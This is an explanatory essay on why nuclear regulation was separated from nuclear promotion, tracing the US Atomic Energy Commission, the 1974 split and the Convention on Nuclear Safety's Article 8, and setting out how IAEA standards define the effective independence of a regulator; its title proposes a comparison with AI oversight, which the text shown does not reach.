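# International legal norms requiring effective independence of nuclear safety regulators, and whether AI oversight could use the same model

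## Why nuclear regulation was separated from nuclear promotion

The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty covering land-based civil nuclear power plants, had 95 parties in April 2024. Each must keep the body that licenses and regulates its plants effectively separate from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes standards for regulators' independence, and states review one another's performance. Governments that want a domestic AI industry and also want it regulated face a similar conflict, so the nuclear system is a natural model to consider. The case for separation is easiest to see in the United States, where one agency both promoted and regulated nuclear energy for twenty years.

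### One agency, two jobs

The US Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, chiefly to run the weapons programme, under a law that gave the government a near-monopoly on the technology. In 1954, Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act that let private companies into the field and made the growth of a commercial nuclear industry a national goal. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute the urgency mostly to the Cold War, because officials feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would get to civilian nuclear power first. The Act required the AEC to continue making weapons, promote commercial nuclear power, and protect the public from its hazards.

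Licensing involved both the second and third tasks. A company needed a permit to build a reactor and later a licence to run it. The AEC's regulatory staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, reviewed each application before the AEC's commissioners decided. But Congress also held the commissioners accountable for how fast reactors were built, and in 1956 a bill that would have required the AEC to build six pilot plants itself narrowly failed.

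The AEC's roles as promoter and regulator first came into serious conflict that year. In January the Power Reactor Development Company, a consortium of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a fast breeder reactor (a type designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it consumes) on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers knew much less about breeders than about the water-cooled designs in earlier applications. The project was also the first to reach licensing under the AEC's own scheme for showing that private industry would invest in reactors. The advisory committee told the commissioners that it did not know enough to be confident the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. It doubted that the company's schedule left time to settle the question and urged a larger programme of experiments.

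Waiting for those answers would have delayed the AEC's showpiece. At a budget hearing in June, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, came under attack for industry's slow progress. He replied that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to be there, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the advisory committee's doubts. The AEC then offered the committee's report to its congressional overseers only if they would keep it confidential, and refused to give it to the governor of Michigan at all. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to grant the permit, with Murray against. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily do so before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting for that assurance "might delay a very important program".

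The AEC did consider safety when it issued the permit. Its staff was more optimistic than the advisory committee because the company had promised to run tests on the open questions, and the permit required the company to resolve the doubts before operating the reactor. The problem was that the commissioners judging whether the evidence was good enough also had reasons unrelated to safety to avoid delay. According to Walker and Wellock, officials found it easier to assume that the safety questions would be answered than to assume that the reactors would be built.

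Congress considered splitting the agency after this episode. The staff of its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit qualified people. That objection matters for any young technology whose experts mostly work on developing it. Congress instead gave the advisory committee a basis in statute, made its reports on licensing cases public and required public hearings on reactor applications. The AEC disliked these provisions but accepted them because they were part of an insurance law that the industry badly wanted. Later the AEC tried to separate regulation from promotion internally. It put regulation under a separate director in 1961 and moved the regulators to a different site in 1963, but the same commissioners still oversaw both functions.

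A decade later, it became clear that the internal separation had changed little. Large reactors depend on an emergency system that floods the core with water if a pipe breaks and the normal coolant escapes. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the AEC's test site in Idaho simulated such a break with an electrically heated core 9 inches long. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. A real core is 144 inches long, and the test rig differed from a power reactor in other ways too, so the result was far from proof that the real systems would fail. But it undermined the methods engineers used to predict that those systems would work.

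The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the Joint Committee. The timing was awkward because utilities wanted faster licences and the AEC's chairman was courting President Nixon's support for the breeder programme. The agency had already moved money from safety research on existing reactors to breeder development, over the complaints of its own regulatory staff and the advisory committee. When the news came out, the AEC's reassurances convinced few of its critics, and the public hearings that followed took up 135 days. This shows a second drawback of the double mandate, which hurts the promoter as well as the public. The AEC may have been right that the problem was manageable, but outsiders had no good way to tell a sincere technical judgement from a promotional one.

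### The split of 1974

By then critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. Its new chairman, James Schlesinger, had told an industry audience in October 1971 that the agency would act as a referee and would no longer fight the industry's battles. The criticism continued, and in 1973 the AEC itself asked for regulation and promotion to be separated by law.

Congress agreed only partly for safety reasons. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and, presumably, do it faster. The Senate Committee on Government Operations (1974), in its report *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, put consolidating energy research first and strengthening the nuclear regulator second. It listed separating regulation from promotion as an "additional purpose", in response to growing criticism that the two were in basic conflict.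 The bill could therefore win votes from critics who thought the AEC was too lax as well as those who thought it was too slow.

In the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, the U.S. Congress abolished the AEC and declared it in the public interest to separate licensing and regulation from the agency's other functions, with adequate resources for each. Development went to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). Regulation went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened on 19 January 1975. Its five members serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Act let the president remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the Supreme Court has since affirmed in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents may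 dismiss the heads of independent agencies.

The NRC took over the AEC's regulatory staff, and four of its first five commissioners had AEC experience, according to Geiger (2026), in *The transformation of the NRC*. The separation changed who had final authority over safety decisions. The people who overruled the advisory committee in 1956 also ran the reactor programme, but after 1975 the people with that power did not. Walker and Wellock judge that the NRC's safety decisions were less likely to be overridden for the sake of development, because no promotional body sat above it. They were writing as the NRC's own historians, which is a reason for some caution, but the change in authority is clear without relying on their judgement.

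### From two accidents to a treaty

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and coolant drained out of the reactor. The operators misread the situation and sharply reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held and very little radioactivity escaped, but around 144,000 people left the area. The NRC was then four years old. Separating regulation from promotion had removed one reason for a regulator to overlook problems, but it could not provide the knowledge or operator training that would have prevented this accident.

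The Three Mile Island accident remained largely an American concern, but when a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986, fallout spread across much of Europe. Other governments learned that their populations depended on Soviet reactor safety. After the Soviet Union broke up, several successor states and former allies were still running older Soviet-designed reactors, often under regulators that had only just been created.

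The IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024) traces the Convention to the aftermath of these two accidents. The IAEA's General Conference, the yearly assembly of its member states, asked for a draft in September 1991. Experts from national governments and regulators met seven times between 1992 and 1994. A diplomatic conference of more than 80 countries adopted the text on 17 June 1994, and it came into force on 24 October 1996.

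The negotiators chose a much lighter system than the international inspectorate they could in principle have created, which would have had its own staff and the power to enter plants and order repairs. The preamble reaffirms that responsibility for nuclear safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant. The parties accept general principles, report on how they apply them, and answer one another's questions. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1995), the set of letters that sent the treaty to the Senate, calls this design an "incentive convention", in which countries join early on undemanding terms and improve over time under repeated review.

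Those letters explain the light design as a whole, so the reasons for doing without inspectors must partly be inferred. One is that the countries whose reactors caused the most concern were the least able to meet a strict standard, and a treaty they could not join would have done nothing for their plants. The U.S. Department of State hoped instead that the Convention would push their governments to back the new domestic regulators. A second reason is that national law already provided the powers of enforcement. Only a national authority could grant or suspend a licence, and the United States could join without new legislation, which would hardly have been possible if the treaty had given foreign officials authority over American plants. Secrecy probably mattered too, since the parties kept their right to protect commercial and security information.

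The choice meant that no international body would police the plants, so the treaty relied entirely on national regulators. It therefore needed to address whom those regulators answered to, which it does in Article 8.

### The IAEA's own double mandate

The IAEA, which services this system, also has a double mandate. Its Statute, in force since 1957, directs it to seek to accelerate and enlarge atomic energy's contribution to peace, health and prosperity, and authorises it to set safety standards. On paper this looks like the combination of promotion and regulation that Congress abolished in the United States.

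The IAEA resembles the AEC only in part, because it does not license power plants and cannot shut one down, so it could not repeat the AEC's 1956 decision. A promotional bias would have to work more indirectly, through softer wording in a standard or a lenient review of a country with ambitious building plans. That is still a concern, and the Convention's separation duty does not protect against it, because the duty applies to states and their regulators and not to the IAEA's own structure.

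The IAEA's safety work is also easy to confuse with its safeguards, for which it is best known. Safeguards inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They measure and account for uranium and plutonium under binding agreements that give them access to the sites. Safety work aims to prevent accidents and limit the harm from them, since a plant that accounts for all its fuel can still be dangerous to run. The Convention gives the IAEA no comparable right of entry for safety work. The independence of safety regulators falls under this much weaker safety regime.

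### Treaty, standard, review and capture

A treaty binds the states that have consented to it, so a party that ignores its duties breaks international law even if nobody can punish it. An IAEA safety standard is generally only a benchmark, which a state may adopt or ignore. A treaty and a standard can have the same content. According to the IAEA, much of the Convention on Nuclear Safety is based on principles that the agency had published as a safety document in 1993. In 1994, states agreed to make those principles binding obligations to one another.

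Peer review here means examination by other states or their regulators. The reviewers ask questions and criticise, but they do not issue judgments. They usually know the subject well. They also know that they will be reviewed themselves, which may make them fair or lenient.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the interests of those it regulates instead of the public's. The AEC is an imperfect example, because Congress had openly ordered it to help the industry. A regulator that is separate on paper can still be captured, for example if it depends on companies for information, if its staff hope to work for them later, or if ministers who favour the industry control its budget. A law that creates a separate agency solves the AEC's problem but not these others. This is why the Convention requires "effective" separation, and why an organisation chart is not enough to determine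 whether a country complies.

A single short clause of the Convention requires states to separate nuclear regulation from promotion, and the IAEA standards add detail, such as what a regulator needs in order to make decisions without undue influence. Under the Convention, each party also reports on its own compliance, and the other parties question it at a review meeting, normally every three years. Separately, a government can invite an Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission, in which foreign regulators and IAEA staff visit the country and compare its regulatory system with the standards. The visiting team can see more than the review meeting, which relies largely on what each state writes about itself, but it comes only if the government asks. Neither can order a state to change anything, so a finding that a regulator lacks independence takes effect only if someone in that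 state acts on it.

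## What Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires

Article 8 has two sentences. The first requires each party to "establish or designate" a regulatory body and equip it for its work. The second requires each party to take appropriate steps to ensure "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any other body concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) contains the official text, the experts' draft, the amendments governments proposed and the minutes of the plenary meetings at the conference that adopted the convention. Whether a regulator complies depends on how one reads a few words in the second sentence and on which body counts as the regulator.

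### Who counts as the regulator

Article 2 defines the regulatory body as "any body or bodies" that the state has legally empowered to license nuclear plants and to regulate them, from site selection to decommissioning. A body's legal powers, not its name, determine whether it meets this definition. If a safety institute examines every reactor and writes a recommendation, but the energy minister signs the licence, the minister is at least part of the regulatory body, and the institute's independence cannot satisfy Article 8 by itself. In the 1956 breeder dispute, the regulatory body in this sense was the AEC's commissioners, not their advisory committee.

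The plural "bodies" lets a state divide the work, for example between a licensing office and an inspectorate. The state must presumably keep each body separate from organisations that promote nuclear energy, since it could otherwise assign awkward decisions to the least separate body. "Establish or designate" also lets a state give the job to an existing organisation, so the Convention does not require a new agency like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress created in 1974.

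The Convention covers only nuclear power plants and the fuel and waste facilities that directly serve them on the same site. A research ministry could therefore both run and license a research reactor without breaching Article 8. Egypt's delegate told the conference that his country had hoped for a treaty that also covered research and military reactors.

### Authority, competence and resources

The regulator must have "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources". The best measure of its authority is Article 7, which lists what national law must provide: safety requirements, a licensing system, inspection, and enforcement up to the revocation of a licence. If a regulator can inspect a plant but nobody can suspend the plant's licence, the state falls short of Article 7. Giving a minister that power would fix this, but the minister's ties to the industry would then matter.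 "Competence" could mean legal remit or expertise, but expertise seems the better reading because "authority" already covers legal remit.

The Convention sets no minimum budget or ratio of inspectors to reactors. The regulator's resources need only be adequate for its "assigned responsibilities", which the state decides. A government could therefore reduce the resources it must provide by giving its regulator fewer responsibilities, but only to a limited extent, because someone must still perform every task in Article 7.

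These requirements also support the regulator's independence. A regulator that cannot do its own calculations has to rely on those of the plant's owner or the promoter's laboratories. A state that moved its regulator out of the energy ministry but left it with too few engineers to question those calculations would breach the first sentence of Article 8, even if it complied with the second.

### How strong the duty to separate is

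The second sentence is binding, but it only requires a party to take "the appropriate steps". A government might therefore argue that it made a reasonable effort and is not in breach, even if promoters of nuclear energy still influence its regulator.

Article 9 shows that the drafters had a firmer formula available. Each party "shall ensure" that prime responsibility for a plant's safety rests with the licence holder, and "shall take the appropriate steps to ensure" that the holder meets that responsibility. The difference makes sense there, because a law can settle who is responsible but can only influence how a company behaves. Article 8 also uses the softer formula, which makes less sense because a government controls how it arranges its own ministries and agencies. The softer wording probably helps a government less than it first appears to, since its steps are hard to call appropriate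 if it could have repealed a promoter's power to overrule the regulator but left it in place.

The U.S. Department of State described the duty in two ways when it sent the treaty to the Senate. In its covering letter, it wrote that the Convention requires parties to take appropriate steps and does not set standards for them to meet. But in its summary of Article 8, it left out "appropriate steps" and wrote that parties must ensure the effective separation of these functions. The summary shows how naturally a government read the clause as a duty to achieve a result, though it is not a considered legal opinion.

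The duty concerns "functions", so a regulator can share a ministry's payroll or premises and need not be a separate legal person. Even a regulator that is a separate legal person does not meet the requirement if a promoter in practice drafts or approves its decisions. The word "effective" supports the second point, since it would add nothing if formal separation were enough.

The phrase "any other body or organization" covers private companies as well as public bodies. It includes utilities, reactor manufacturers, research agencies with breeder programmes, and energy ministries with targets for new plants. Involvement in either the promotion or the use of nuclear energy is enough, so a finance ministry that holds the state's shares in a nuclear utility arguably counts.

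Article 8 requires effective separation between the regulator's functions and those of any other body concerned with the promotion or use of nuclear energy. This requirement is harder to apply at the top of government. A cabinet that has adopted a reactor-building programme is concerned with promotion in the ordinary sense, and most regulators answer in some way to a cabinet or parliament. If the government as a whole counted as another body, hardly any regulator in a country that favours nuclear power could comply, which cannot be what the parties meant. The limit must lie somewhere between the energy ministry and the state as a whole, but the Convention does not specify where.

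The preamble partly explains this vagueness. In it, the parties commit themselves to fundamental principles rather than "detailed safety standards", and recognise that international guidelines, updated from time to time, can guide them. A party therefore does not breach Article 8 merely by departing from one of the IAEA's criteria for an independent regulator. Other parties can still cite the criterion as evidence of what effective separation takes in practice.

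### What the wording leaves open

Article 8 does not forbid placing the regulator inside a ministry. An environment ministry with no part in building plants raises little difficulty. If the ministry also runs energy policy, the state has to show that it separates the minister's promotional work from licensing decisions, for instance through a law barring the minister from giving instructions on individual cases.

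It is harder to say whether Article 8 allows the head of government to direct the regulator. The Convention requires separation from promoters and users of nuclear energy, and a president or prime minister is not obviously either. They may have a legitimate interest in how quickly the regulator handles applications. But the same person usually also directs the energy ministry, so an order to approve a particular reactor would indirectly bring the promoter's interest into the decision.

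Article 8 also has no rule on how long regulators serve or when a government may remove them, a question now in dispute in the United States. Supporters of a free power to dismiss can argue that regulators still make the decisions and that elected leaders need to be able to replace officials who do the job badly. The argument against it is that a regulator who expects to lose her job for refusing a licence will take that into account even if nobody gives her an order. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether separation is still effective in such a case, because the government has no need to dismiss a regulator who gives in to the threat.

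Article 8 requires the regulator to have adequate funding but does not specify the source. Fees from licence holders can give a regulator an income that ministers find hard to cut, but they also tie its budget to the number of plants that stay open. Who sets the fees probably matters more than who pays them. A utility would have some leverage over its regulator if it could renegotiate its fee every year, and much less if parliament fixed the fee by law.

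Although Article 8 does not mention these points, a government could still breach it by handling any of them so badly that separation stopped being effective. A critic would have to prove that effect and could not rely on the statute alone.

### What the drafting record shows

A group of legal and technical experts under Z. Domaratzki of Canada wrote the draft, and states adopted its separation duty word for word. The IAEA's conference volume lists fifteen papers from delegations, most of them proposing amendments, but none would have changed the duty. The only proposal on Article 8 was Russia's, for a tidier cross-reference in the first sentence. Iraq asked for a paragraph in Article 7 explaining the regulatory body's role in applying the Convention, but the final text does not include one.

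The minutes cover only the plenary meetings, and no delegate in them discusses ministries, dismissal or fees. The experts may have argued over whether to write "separation" or "independence", but the published record includes no such debate. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, came closest to the subject in his opening speech, when he called a "legally based, independent, technically strong regulatory authority" a necessary basis for safety. He was explaining why the IAEA had begun offering peer reviews of regulators in 1989, not interpreting Article 8. The delegates were clearly familiar with the idea of an independent regulator. Their choice of "separation" does not show that they rejected independence, because they may have thought the two words meant much the same.

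The delegates discussed how specific the treaty as a whole should be. Austria would have preferred mandatory minimum technical standards and a regulatory role for the IAEA like the one it has in safeguards. Nigeria hoped to add specific safety standards in the near future. The American delegate defended the general wording, arguing that detailed technical provisions would intrude on each government's responsibility for regulating its own industry. Switzerland warned against reopening a consensus that had been difficult to reach, and preferred an imperfect convention to none. These exchanges help explain why Article 8 is so short, although they concerned engineering more than the position of regulators. More than 120 experts from 53 countries had worked on the draft, and a precise rule about ministries or terms of office would have given many governments a reason to object.

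### The Joint Convention's "effective independence"

In September 1997 states adopted a companion treaty, the Joint Convention on the safety of spent fuel and radioactive waste management. Slovenia's official gazette, Uradni list RS, printed the English text in the law ratifying the treaty, *Zakon ratifikaciji Skupne konvencije o varnosti ravnanja z izrabljenim gorivom in varnosti* (1999). The first paragraph of the treaty's Article 20 repeats the first sentence of Article 8 almost unchanged. The second paragraph differs from Article 8 by requiring "effective independence of the regulatory functions from other functions" where an organisation both manages spent fuel or waste and regulates it.

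This clause accepts an arrangement that Article 8 does not mention, in which one organisation both manages waste and regulates it, even though "independence" sounds like a stronger demand than "separation". It also lets each party act in accordance with its own legislative and regulatory framework. As worded, it does not apply to a waste regulator that manages no waste itself but works under a ministry that promotes nuclear power, whereas Article 8 would cover the equivalent regulator of power plants.

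The difference probably arises because waste can outlast the company that produced it. When there is no licence holder or other responsible party, Article 21 of the Joint Convention makes the state responsible, and public bodies will then often manage the waste as well as regulate it.

Article 8 refers to any "other" body that promotes nuclear energy, so its wording favours the view that the regulator and the promoter are different bodies. A government with a combined agency for power plants might cite the Joint Convention as proof that regulatory functions can be independent inside a single organisation. Critics could reply that states wrote a special clause in that treaty when they wanted to allow for combined organisations, and that Article 8 contains no such clause. But the Joint Convention is a later treaty on a different subject, so it is only modest evidence of what Article 8 means.

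### What follows from a breach

If one party believes that another's regulator is not effectively separate, Article 29 requires them to consult at a meeting of the parties "with a view to resolving the disagreement". The Convention sets out no further procedure, creates no court or arbitration panel, and gives no one the power to fine, suspend or expel a party. Two governments could agree to take their dispute to a court, but neither could use the Convention to force the other to do so.

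Even the consultation can be slow, because ordinary review meetings may be three years apart and a government needs the support of a majority of the parties to call an extraordinary one. The debates on national reports are confidential, and the parties adopt their public summary by consensus, so a state under criticism can object to the inclusion of a finding against it.

The Joint Convention goes slightly further. If consultation fails, Article 38 allows states to use mediation, conciliation and arbitration under international law, though its wording does not appear to oblige an unwilling state to accept any of them.

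At the conference on the Convention on Nuclear Safety, Iraq proposed a right to inspect power plants and measures against any state that failed to shut one down when required. Neither proposal appears in the final text. Brazil's delegate wanted the meetings to encourage a safety culture through education, without punitive measures, and the American delegate said the Convention did not seek to punish parties that failed to satisfy its principles. Belgium, Brazil, India, Israel and the United States jointly proposed non-binding guidance on national reports, under which a state that could not demonstrate compliance with an obligation would describe what it was doing or planning to do about it.

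Blix thought the practical difference between a well-developed recommendation and a binding convention was "perhaps not very great", although states felt considerably more committed to a convention. For Article 8, that commitment is mainly useful to a government's critics. A regulator resisting pressure, or an opposition party, can point out that the government accepted a legal duty, which is harder to dismiss than advice from the IAEA. A government that finds the duty intolerable can leave the Convention on one year's notice.

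### Applying the clause to four designs

Suppose four countries run commercial reactors and want more of them. Each gives its regulator enough money and staff, so the only issue is separation.

A state might have a single agency with one division that promotes reactors and another that licenses them. This arrangement clearly fails Article 8 if the same head or board has the final say over both divisions, as the AEC's commissioners did. The agency's lawyers could argue that the article requires separation only from "any other body", and that here there is no other body. But on that reading a state could escape the duty by merging its regulator with its promoter, which would defeat the purpose of the clause. The arrangement arguably complies only if each division has its own budget and final legal authority.

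American practice offers slight support for the combined agency. In 1995 the U.S. Department of State told the Senate that the Convention covered the Experimental Breeder Reactor-II, which came under the Department of Energy, and that the United States needed no new legislation to comply. The Department of Energy had inherited the AEC's development work, so it had both development duties and jurisdiction over a covered reactor. The summary of Article 8 does not explain how the separation duty applied in this case. The officials may have thought an internal division was enough, or may not have considered the point.

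Another country might have a separate regulator that reports to its atomic energy commission, which builds and promotes reactors. This design clearly fails Article 8 if the commission can reverse the regulator's decisions, because the promoter then has the final say, even though the design looks better on an organisation chart than two divisions of one agency. If the commission controls only appointments and the budget, the state has a weak argument that it complies. Its case would be stronger if "reporting" meant only submitting an annual report, and the regulator could refuse a licence or close a plant without asking the commission.

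Whether a regulator under the energy minister complies with Article 8 is arguable, and depends first on who signs the licence. If the minister does, the promoter is itself the regulatory body and the arrangement does not comply. If the head of the regulator signs, and the law prevents the minister from instructing her or reversing her decisions, the two functions are separate in law. The remaining question is whether the minister's power over her budget and post makes that separation ineffective. The government could usually have placed the regulator under a minister with no stake in nuclear power. Because that step is easy, a government that did not take it will find it harder to claim that it took the appropriate steps, even if it replies that every agency has to answer to someone.

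The last country has a stand-alone commission that issues its own licences and has no promotional body above it, but the president can dismiss its members at will. This arrangement comes closest to compliance, and probably complies on the day the law takes effect. Its compliance becomes doubtful if the president also leads the reactor-building programme, and more so if he dismisses a member shortly after an unwelcome safety decision. Another party to the Convention could then argue that the separation was no longer effective. The breach would be arguable rather than clear, because Article 8 contains no rule on tenure. Fixed terms, with removal only for misconduct, would remove most of the doubt, but the Convention does not require them.

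## How IAEA safety standards define independence

Article 8 of the Convention leaves open who may approve a regulator's budget and how closely a minister may supervise the regulator. The IAEA gives fuller answers in its safety standards, where it calls for "effective independence", meaning that a regulator can make safety decisions without undue influence. Most of the detail is in the documents with the least authority, so the authority of a criterion depends on which document it comes from.

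### Four documents

The most general IAEA safety standard is the *Fundamental Safety Principles* (SF-1) of 2006. Its Principle 2, which also appears in the IAEA's *Establishing the Infrastructure for Radiation Safety*, calls for an effective legal and governmental framework for safety, "including an independent regulatory body". That sentence does not specify whom the regulator should be independent of or how to check its independence.

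The IAEA's safety requirements sit below its principles. The requirements for regulators are in *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety*, known as GSR Part 1, which was published in 2010 and has since been replaced by a revised edition, Rev. 1. IAEA (2025), a draft guide on learning from regulatory experience, still relies on Rev. 1. Below the requirements are guides that explain how to meet them. The main guide on independence is *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* (2018), known as GSG-12.

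The fourth document, INSAG-17, is the IAEA's *Independence in Regulatory Decision Making* (2003), a 17-page report by a group of experts who advise the agency's director general. It is not a standard, but it is the oldest of the four documents, and several of its points recur almost word for word in GSG-12, including the warning against funding a regulator from fines. Some of the IAEA's thinking on independence therefore began as expert advice and later became part of a standard.

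### When the standards bind

The IAEA writes its requirements with "shall" and its guides with "should". A state that falls short of a requirement must take measures to reach the required level of safety. With a guide, it can take either the recommended measures or equivalent ones. The recommendation that a ministry promoting nuclear power should not approve the regulator's budget is in a guide, GSG-12. A government that doesn't follow it could therefore argue that it has an equivalent safeguard, such as a parliament that regularly restores whatever the ministry cuts. It would still have to meet the requirement that the regulator be effectively independent.

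Even a standard that uses "shall" does not legally bind every state. The IAEA's Statute requires the agency to follow the standards in its own operations, and states to follow them in operations that the agency assists. Many states have also written standards into their national law, which their own courts and officials can enforce. Otherwise, a government may depart from the standards without breaking any legal obligation to the IAEA.

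The standards can still help show what Article 8 means. The IAEA describes them as a reliable way for parties to fulfil their duties under the safety conventions, which gives a government that follows them a good defence. A government that departs from them will probably have to explain how its own arrangement keeps the regulator separate. It would also struggle to dismiss the standards as the opinion of the IAEA's staff, because member states may nominate experts to the drafting committees and comment on drafts, and a commission that includes senior government officials endorses the final text.

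But approving a standard does not mean agreeing on how to interpret a treaty. Many of the experts come from regulatory bodies, which have an interest in strong protections for regulators, and not all IAEA members are parties to the Convention. The standards also go further than Article 8, because GSR Part 1 covers political pressure from any source. A critic can fairly use the standards to explain what separation from a promoter involves, but reading every criterion into Article 8 would stretch its meaning.

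INSAG-17, a report by the IAEA's advisers, treats effective separation as something a regulator needs in order to work independently. This supports reading Article 8 to mean that a separate agency is not enough if promoters still shape its decisions.

### What the government must provide

Requirement 3 of GSR Part 1 obliges a government to establish a regulator by law and give it the authority, competence and resources to do its job. Requirement 4 obliges the government to ensure that the regulator is effectively independent in its safety decisions and functionally separate from anyone whose duties or interests could unduly influence those decisions. The paragraphs under Requirement 4 set more specific conditions, though the IAEA leaves reviewers to judge what counts as proof.

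The regulator needs enough authority to make its own decisions throughout a plant's life, including during an accident. A reviewer would look for this authority in the statute, which should let the regulator issue, refuse and suspend licences. The reviewer would also check who signed recent decisions and whether a minister reversed any of them. If a regulator has never suspended a licence, its inspection reports would help show whether the plants were well run or the regulator was afraid to act.

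A regulator also needs enough competent staff. According to the IAEA, they should understand the technology, the companies they regulate, and the legal process of regulation. Data on headcount and qualifications are easy to collect but do not prove much. Better evidence would be a file showing that the regulator's own engineers checked a company's safety analysis, found a mistake and made the company correct it.

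GSR Part 1 requires only that the regulator have sufficient resources, and GSG-12 contains the practical rules on funding. Funding should be stable and have a legal basis. It can include fees from the industry, but the budget should not depend on fines, presumably because a regulator funded by fines would lose income when companies complied. Only parts of government that are neutral about nuclear energy should approve the budget, and the regulator should decide how to divide it among its tasks. A reviewer could compare the regulator's budget requests over several years with what it received, find out who made any cuts, and check whether the cuts followed an unpopular decision.

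The condition on pressure is the most sweeping. A regulator "shall be free from any pressures associated with political circumstances or economic conditions", and from pressure by government departments, licence holders or other organisations. The condition makes more sense if it covers only the "undue influences" mentioned in its opening words, because companies and politicians will always want things from a regulator and none could avoid all pressure. INSAG-17, a report by the IAEA's advisers, also stresses that only unwarranted interference is a threat. Legislators have a legitimate role in making the law, and companies have one in technical discussions.

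Pressure is also the hardest condition to prove, because a minister is unlikely to pressure a regulator in writing, so a reviewer has to look for indirect evidence. If the regulator's staff advised against a licence and its head granted it a week after meeting the minister, the file should record what changed. The AEC's 1956 breeder permit would have failed this test, because the commissioners openly cited the programme's importance as a reason not to wait.

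The regulator must also be able to advise the government independently on safety, with access to its highest levels. This prevents an energy ministry from softening a warning before the cabinet sees it. An assessor could check for this access by tracing the route a critical report took and finding out whether the regulator could publish it. However, this access also lets a prime minister pressure the regulator directly.

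GSR Part 1 covers conflicts of interest in both the regulator and its staff. The government must not give the regulator tasks that conflict with its safety work, such as attracting investment in new reactors. If a government department runs a reactor, the regulator must be separate from that department. Staff must have no direct or indirect interest in the companies they regulate beyond what their work requires. A reviewer could check the regulator's statutory duties, staff declarations of shareholdings, and records of officials who withdrew from a case.

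Under Requirement 17, the regulator itself must carry out its functions without compromising its independence. A government could fully satisfy Requirement 4 and still have a regulator that fails Requirement 17, for example if the regulator's managers routinely clear their decisions with the industry first. The regulator may hire from the industry but must take special care when it does. Evidence of that care would include training for these recruits and a rule that keeps them off their former employer's cases for a time.

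### Why some ties to government remain

The IAEA accepts that a regulator "cannot be absolutely independent in all respects" of the rest of government, because it spends public money and gets its powers from a law that parliament can change. Complete separation would leave nobody able to replace incompetent managers. The IAEA also wants the regulator to answer to the government and the public for its performance, for instance through audits and published peer reviews.

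INSAG-17, a report by the IAEA's advisers, distinguishes legitimate supervision from interference. It says that politicians should not interfere in specific safety decisions, but that the regulator should account for its overall performance. If an audit finds the regulator's work unsatisfactory, the government and parliament should make sure it is corrected. Companies and other interested parties should be able to appeal against decisions through a legal procedure. A minister may therefore ask why licence reviews take six years, or propose a simpler law, but may not ask the regulator to issue a particular licence by June.

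Some cases fall between these two. A government might set a general deadline for all applications when only one is pending and the regulator has doubts about it. It could defend the deadline by quoting the IAEA's SF-1, which states that safety has to be achieved "without unduly limiting the operation of facilities". Whether the deadline amounted to interference would depend on whether the regulator could still refuse the application or ask for more time.

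According to INSAG-17, a regulator should in this respect resemble a court more than a ministry. The comparison works for individual licences, where the regulator should hear the parties and give reasons, but less well for its other tasks. Courts do not inspect reactors or write the rules they apply, and elected politicians have a better claim to a say in general rules than in individual licences. Many legal systems also protect judges against dismissal, but neither Article 8 nor GSG-12's paragraphs on independence set a term of office for the head of the regulator or limit that person's removal.

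### Independence from whom

A regulator can be independent of the industry without being independent of politicians, because companies and politicians influence it in different ways. A company can offer jobs to the regulator's staff or control the data they need. INSAG-17 calls for independence from both private and state-owned companies. A ministry that promotes nuclear power can cut the regulator's budget or delay an appointment. A head of government may have less interest in any single plant but can often replace the regulator's leaders.

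Protecting a regulator from one of these can leave it more exposed to another. Moving it from the energy ministry to the president's office removes a promoter of nuclear power from its chain of command and gives it the access to senior leaders that the IAEA wants. But the move also puts the regulator closer to the one politician who can overrule every ministry, and it may not help at all if the president has promised ten new reactors.

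INSAG-17 also calls for independence from groups that oppose nuclear technology, which Article 8 does not mention. A minister from an anti-nuclear party who ordered a regulator to find a reason to close a safe plant would be interfering in a safety decision just as much as one who ordered it to approve an unsafe plant. Parliament may still phase out nuclear power by law, because that is a decision about energy policy and the regulator does not have to present it as a safety finding.

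### Law, practice and reputation

A regulator's independence in law depends on what statutes allow and forbid, while its independence in practice depends on how people reach decisions. A regulator with strong legal powers may never use them against a favoured company. Weak legal protection doesn't always lead to interference, since ministers may respect a regulator's judgement and leave it alone for years.

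The second arrangement can produce good decisions, but it lasts only as long as ministers behave well. This is why the IAEA's advisers want the regulator's status and powers set out in laws or decrees made at the highest political level. World Nuclear News' *IAEA team completes review of Indian regulator* reported that international reviewers likewise recommended that India's government embed the regulator's independence in law. A law forces a government that wants to weaken the regulator to do so more openly, though it does not prevent every threat.

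In GSG-12, the IAEA argues that a regulator's credibility depends on whether the public regards it as independent. The Institute On Governance's *Regulatory Independence* (2007), a report for Canada's nuclear regulator, also includes perception in its subtitle, "Law, Practice and Perception". Reputation is weak evidence of independence, however, because the public may trust a captured regulator that communicates well, or distrust an independent one after an accident it could not have prevented.

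### A regulator that depends on the companies

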